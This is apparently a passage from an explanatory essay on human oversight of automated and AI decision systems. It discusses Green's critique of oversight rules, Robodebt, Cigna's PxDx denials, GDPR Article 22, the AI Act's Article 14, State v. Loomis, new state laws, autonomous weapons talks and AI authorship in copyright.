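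Many users stop approving an AI agent's steps one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening. This could be a sensible use of attention, since someone who reads only the surprising steps may read them properly. These figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time.

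People are warier when they imagine an agent handling their private lives. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people choose among AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. But the tasks were hypothetical, so participants who refused an agent didn't have to do the work themselves, as a programmer who refuses a real one would.

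### Green's case against oversight rules

Green uses evidence of this kind to criticize policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He collected 41 of them, including laws and guidelines. Twenty restrict only decisions made "solely" by machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having somebody click a button. Others require that officials be free to disagree with the algorithm, or that their oversight be "meaningful", which usually means they can override the system, understand it and consider everything relevant. His first objection to these policies is that there is hardly any evidence that people can do these things well.

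An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. This is paradoxical because judging whether a prediction is right is at least as hard as making one.

His second objection would matter even if some reviewers were good. A rule that permits an algorithm as long as a person oversees it lets agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to defend. Green's example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016), which allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing provided it didn't determine the sentence. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and its errors and bias could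 then affect those sentences.

The rule also gives people someone to blame when something goes wrong. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The software companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", though he had also said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such software in Detroit were more responsible than the detective.

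He wants to move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight it proposes. Some uses would be ruled out however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. If a decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm should do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make decisions worse. In cases between these two, people should decide alone unless tests show that the algorithm improves their decisions. The public would then review the agency's report, and the agency couldn't go ahead without approval.

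Some of these ideas are gaining acceptance. Wilson and colleagues advise anyone who hears that a human is in the loop to ask what effect the human has and what evidence shows it. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor, lists mistaken assumptions about oversight, including that people and machines work better together and that explanations improve oversight.

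Green's proposal would be slow, and a town council may not have anyone who can evaluate an algorithm. Public approval doesn't guarantee a good system, since voters might approve one that treats people on benefits harshly. But the demand for evidence is hard to dispute, because an office that doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch can't tell whether the reviewers it pays are helping.

### Where review has worked

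Green mentions the Allegheny screeners in half a sentence, as an exception. They deserve more weight, because they were dealing with a malfunction, while most of the evidence against reviewers concerns their average performance when the system is working properly. Suppose the reviewer from the table, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions, works with a system that errs on 1% of claims. In an ordinary month of 1,000 claims, she adds about six errors on balance. If a fault like Allegheny's pushes the error rate to 30%, she cuts that month's errors from 300 to 187. Over time, she prevents more errors than she adds if such faults occur in more than about one month in 20.

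This is a reason to have someone review files, though not necessarily all of them. If she read a random 100 of the 1,000, she would override one or two in an ordinary month and about 13 in the bad one. The office could then stop the system and redo the month's claims.

Reviewers have done best when they knew something that the system didn't. The screeners had the phone call and the original records, and the successful bail judges had seen the defendant. A caseworker who reads only the system's summary has no such extra information. Reviewers also do better when they are good at the task without the machine, as people were in the bird task. This is another reason to worry about recruits who have never decided a claim by themselves.

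The office can choose which claims its reviewers check. Suppose 30 of the system's 50 errors fall among the 100 claims with very short medical reports. The reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% of correct decisions would raise the total number of errors to 58.5 if she reviewed all 1,000 claims. If she reviewed only those 100, she would catch 12 errors and create about two, lowering the total to about 40. She would also have 12 minutes for each file instead of 72 seconds, so she would probably catch more.

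The office can't calculate any of these figures until it measures c and f for its own staff. It can do this by mixing in files whose right answers it already knows, some with a correct decision attached and some with a wrong one. The files with correct decisions matter as much as the others, and the office needs a lot of them. With 100, a reviewer who wrongly overrides 1% would make about one mistake and a reviewer who wrongly overrides 3% would make about three, a difference that could easily be luck. With 1,000, they would make about 10 and 30. The reviewers shouldn't know which files are the test, or the office will learn only how carefully they read when they think they're being watched.

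## Inquiries, court rulings and laws

An office that never measures how well its reviewers perform may find out from a royal commission or a lawsuit. Two such cases have detailed public records. In Australia, the government replaced human checks on benefit payments with a simple program. In the United States, the health insurer Cigna kept doctors involved in its decisions, but they reportedly spent about a second on each denial.

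### Robodebt

In a scheme that became known as Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services used a computer program from 2015 to 2019 to look for people it had overpaid in benefits since 2010. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals, so the program, which didn't use AI, divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what each person had reported. Officials had previously looked into such mismatches themselves, but under Robodebt people had to disprove the debt.

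Suppose a student has no income for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. She reports it all correctly. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on the benefit, and the program calculates that she owes money. An expert who reported to the later inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging suits people with stable earnings and is especially unreliable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

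*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for an inquiry, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. It found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

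People also had trouble reaching anyone who could explain a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that didn't say how a debt had arisen and, for certain periods, gave no phone number. The department hired temporary staff to answer questions, but they didn't have the expertise.

Caseworkers would not necessarily have prevented all this. A caseworker could have cleared the student in minutes by phoning her employer, but would have produced the same debt as the program if instructed to divide by 26. The government changed the rule and removed the checks at the same time, but only the new rule was unlawful.

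Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging, Community Legal Centres Australia reports, yet the scheme continued until November 2019. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everybody else's income. The Commission's proposal for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, which The Standard lists among its recommendations, is aimed at that problem.

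### Who answered for it

Australian social security law lets the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as made by its Secretary, the department's top official. A person is therefore formally responsible for an automated decision, but it took much longer to establish what particular people had done.

The Australian Public Service Commission ran inquiries into 16 officials and found that 12 had breached the service's code of conduct. According to ACOSS, a welfare organisation, they committed 97 breaches, including 25 by two former departmental secretaries, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Austaxpolicy reports that four people still in the public service received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions. Those who had left the service, including both secretaries, could not be penalised.

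The Royal Commission had also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). NACC (2026), published in March, found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions to its investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence wasn't strong enough.

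Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the other four included Scott Morrison, who was minister for social services when the scheme began and later became prime minister. The NACC found no corrupt conduct by him. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) said this finding cleared him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he had misled cabinet.

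Robodebt therefore doesn't fit the idea of a responsibility gap well. Investigators identified particular people who hid what they knew. But the corruption findings against two officials were for misleading other officials, not for dividing annual incomes by 26 or leaving people without a phone number to call. The findings also required a royal commission and came more than six years after the scheme ended. Putting a caseworker's name at the bottom of each letter would have made little difference, though people might have blamed the caseworker.

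### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments that it accepts for each diagnosis. If a claim doesn't match the list, the system flags it, and one of the company's doctors signs the denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

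A former Cigna doctor told reporters that the company's doctors would "click and submit", and that 50 denials took about ten seconds. Cigna said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the process was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after patients have had their care, so they affect only who pays.

One patient in the report, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor himself. Cigna refused to pay $350 for his blood test, saying it was not medically necessary, though the test had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency that his own doctor suspected. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

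Patients in California sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in March 2025, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Under the insurance plans, a medical director was to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the system. Drozd found that the plain language of the plans didn't allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request can't even oversee the algorithm.

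This is one of the clearest judicial statements that rubber-stamping isn't deciding, but the judge did not find that Cigna's doctors were rubber-stamping. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. He did look at evidence on one point, and it favoured Cigna by showing that three of the six plaintiffs, including the one the case is named after, had never gone through PxDx. He also dismissed all the plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment.

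Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer that PxDx is an algorithm. Hilton reports in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna has also called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services go through PxDx.

A third patient with a remaining claim left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two, according to *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, both sides proposed a timetable in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which the two patients would file their request to represent other patients on 29 October 2026. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

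A single case can show that something is possible and, if the records are good enough, how it happened. Robodebt shows that a government can run an unlawful program for four years despite repeated tribunal rulings. If the allegations against Cigna are true, they show that a doctor's signature doesn't guarantee that the doctor exercised judgment. Neither case can show how often such things happen, because people don't set up inquiries into programs that work. The cases also provide little evidence on whether an AI system that read the whole file would do better or worse than a caseworker, since both programs applied crude rules to a few facts.

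### When a decision is "solely" automated

In European law, some rights depend on how much a human is involved in a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and includes safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data such as medical records.

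Refusing the woman's benefit clearly has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 applies depends on the word "solely". If one click by a caseworker were enough to make a decision human, the office could easily avoid Article 22. To prevent this, guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require meaningful oversight by somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. On this reading, Article 22 still applies when the caseworker approves four hundred refusals without reading them.

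The EU Court of Justice removed another way to avoid the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

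The Court worried that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The woman could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't have one, and SCHUFA, which did, wouldn't have to give it to her. The bank relied on the score much as the fighter pilot relies on an icon that a machine has labelled. The judgment leaves it unclear how strongly a person must rely on a score before the rule applies. In the benefits office, a court might look at how often caseworkers depart from the system's recommendation, but a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove rubber-stamping, and neither does the 93% approval rate for AI agents.

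In February 2025, the Court went further in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the company had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. One suitable method is to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025. The new wording would list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would also make clear that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The present Article 22 applies unless EU lawmakers adopt the proposal, which is separate from the 2026 law that changed the dates in the AI Act.

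The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, which would include the medical reports in a disability claim. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. A British social security Act from 1998 also allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation.

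### Article 14, clause by clause

Unlike the GDPR, the EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that develop "high-risk" systems, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it would probably cover the office's system. Article 14 deals with human oversight.

| Clause | What it requires | What it could mean in the benefits office |
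|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | Developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use | Caseworkers need a screen that lets them examine a refusal |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | The supplier should expect some caseworkers to rubber-stamp |
| 14(3) | Oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context; the developer builds it in, specifies it for the user, or both | The supplier can leave some measures to the office |
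| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and watch for malfunctions | Caseworkers should know about the trouble with short medical reports |
| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias | Training, or reminders on the screen |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly | A caseworker should know what a score of 70 means |
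| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output | She can award a benefit that the system refused |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar | A supervisor can halt the refusals |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control | Doesn't apply |

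Only the last clause requires anybody to approve a particular result. The others require that people be able to oversee the system, so a person on the loop who rarely steps in could satisfy them. Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An organisation that set a target of four hundred files a day would find it hard to meet that requirement.

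Article 14 covers most of what reviewers need, but not time. Green goes further and demands that institutions test whether oversight works before relying on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027 for systems like the office's.

### A risk score in a sentencing court

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide how a judge may use a computer-generated risk score in sentencing. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and received six years in prison. The judge had mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret, and that using a score based on group data denied him an individual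 sentence.

The court rejected his appeal in 2016. It ruled that a score may not determine the sentence and that judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. It also required any report containing scores to warn the judge, among other things, that the method was secret, that the scores identified groups of high-risk offenders rather than individuals, that some studies suggested they overrated the risk from minority offenders, and that nobody had yet checked their accuracy on people in Wisconsin.

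The limits are difficult to enforce. A judge who gives a six-year sentence can nearly always find reasons for it in the offence and the offender's record. She may sincerely believe that the score made no difference, just as the passers-by who picked the stockings on the far right sincerely believed that position made no difference. The only way to test her belief would be to have her sentence the same person without seeing the score.

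### The newest state laws

Several American states have recently written human involvement into their statutes, and small differences in wording matter a great deal.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each insurance denial made on grounds of medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would plainly break this rule. It is harder to judge whether a doctor who spends a minute on each claim and always agrees with the software is breaking it. An insurer's own logs may be the best evidence of how its doctors review claims, as they were for the reporters who investigated Cigna.

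California has long allowed only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care for lack of medical necessity, and the patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. Since 2025, another California law has barred AI and other software from making such denials and required the professional to consider the patient's clinical history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law goes further, forbidding companies that review insurance claims from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

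On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. In October 2025, he had vetoed an earlier bill on AI in workplace decisions. Such a ban protects a warehouse worker from a program that dismisses her automatically when her speed falls below a target. It protects her much less if a manager confirms the program's decisions every Friday, unless the courts treat the manager's confirmation as Drozd treated the button.

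California's privacy regulator has tried to define the missing ingredient. Under rules that businesses must follow from January 2027, human involvement in an important decision means that a person knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business has to treat the decision as automated. A rubber-stamping caseworker would fail the second condition, because she doesn't review anything. (The rules apply to businesses, so they wouldn't bind a state benefits office.)

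### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

These laws give people three different things that all sometimes go by the name of a right to a human decision.

| Form | Example | When a person becomes involved |
|---|---|---|
| Contest the decision before a human | GDPR Article 22, where a contract or consent allows automation | After the decision, if the individual objects |
| Opt out of AI | California's privacy rules | Before the decision, if the individual asks |
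| Exclude machines | Texas's rule on insurance denials | In every case |

The right to contest requires the least human review, because a person looks only at disputed cases, but it helps only people who use it. Suppose the benefits system wrongly refuses 50 people and 5% of them appeal, the rate Cigna expected of its patients. Only two or three would reach a human reviewer. People with a good case may be more likely to appeal, but someone who needs help with washing and dressing may also find appealing harder than most people do. Van Terheyden still needed two appeals, though he was a doctor with a clear test result.

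Opting out lets people get a human decision without first waiting for a wrong one from the system, and it respects those who want a person to judge them. But the woman would have to choose without knowing whether a caseworker or the system would treat her better. If caseworkers miss page two more often than the system does, opting out would lower her chance of a correct decision. The office would also need enough caseworkers for everybody who opts out, and those people might face a long queue. California lets businesses refuse an opt-out if they offer an appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision, so the right to opt out may often become a right to appeal.

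Excluding machines from decisions protects people who don't know their rights. It is also the only kind of rule that fits the argument from role-reversibility, which holds that a machine's judgment lacks something whether or not anyone objects. But it prevents people from choosing a machine when they would prefer one. In 2025, Illinois similarly barred AI systems from making therapeutic decisions, while still letting therapists use them for paperwork. A lonely person who can't afford a therapist might reasonably complain. Such bans can also be hard to enforce, because a doctor can type the facts of a claim into a chatbot and present its answer as her own.

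Huq's well-calibrated machine would be a fourth option, suited to a claimant who cares only about getting the right result. The most useful right for the woman might combine an explanation of how the system interpreted page two with a later review by someone who reads that page.

### Weapons

Campaigners also want governments to exclude machines from some decisions in war. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its current task is to settle the elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026, and its last scheduled session before then is from 31 August to 4 September. Drafts have referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but people could disagree widely about when this requires a person to approve an attack. No treaty specifically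 governs autonomous weapons yet. The UN Secretary-General has called for a binding one by the end of 2026, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted for further talks, with 166 states in favour and three against. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

### Who can be an author

Copyright law treats identical works differently because of where they came from. In a 1936 case, the American judge Learned Hand imagined someone who had never come across Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" but by some magic composed it again, word for word. That person would be an author and could stop others from copying the new poem, though anyone could still copy Keats's.

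American copyright law requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and named his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its only author. The Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. A painter who had never seen Thaler's picture but painted an identical one would have copyright in her work, even though his picture has none.

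The appeals court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act. The Act gives copyright to authors, ties its length to an author's lifetime, and refers to an author's heirs, signature and nationality, none of which makes sense for a machine. The underlying purpose is to encourage people to create things, and a program doesn't need encouragement. Like the rule about banknotes, this one rests on incentives and property. It determines who may stop others from copying a picture, not whether the painter's version is better. Other countries have made different choices. Under the UK's 1988 copyright Act, copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author belongs to whoever made the arrangements for its creation, and lasts 50 years.

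When a person uses AI to make a work, the US Copyright Office tries to separate the person's contribution from the AI's. In 2023, it registered the text of a comic book and the author's arrangement of the text and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which she had made with an image generator. In a 2025 report, the Office concluded that with current technology, prompts alone don't give a user enough control to be the author of the result. A person can still claim copyright in what she adds or changes herself.

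Jason Allen applied to the US Copyright Office to register the picture that had won him the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair. His application didn't mention AI, but the examiner asked about it because the prize had been in the news. Allen said that he had used at least 624 prompts. The Office refused to register the picture in 2023 because he wouldn't disclaim the parts that the image generator had made, and he has sued.
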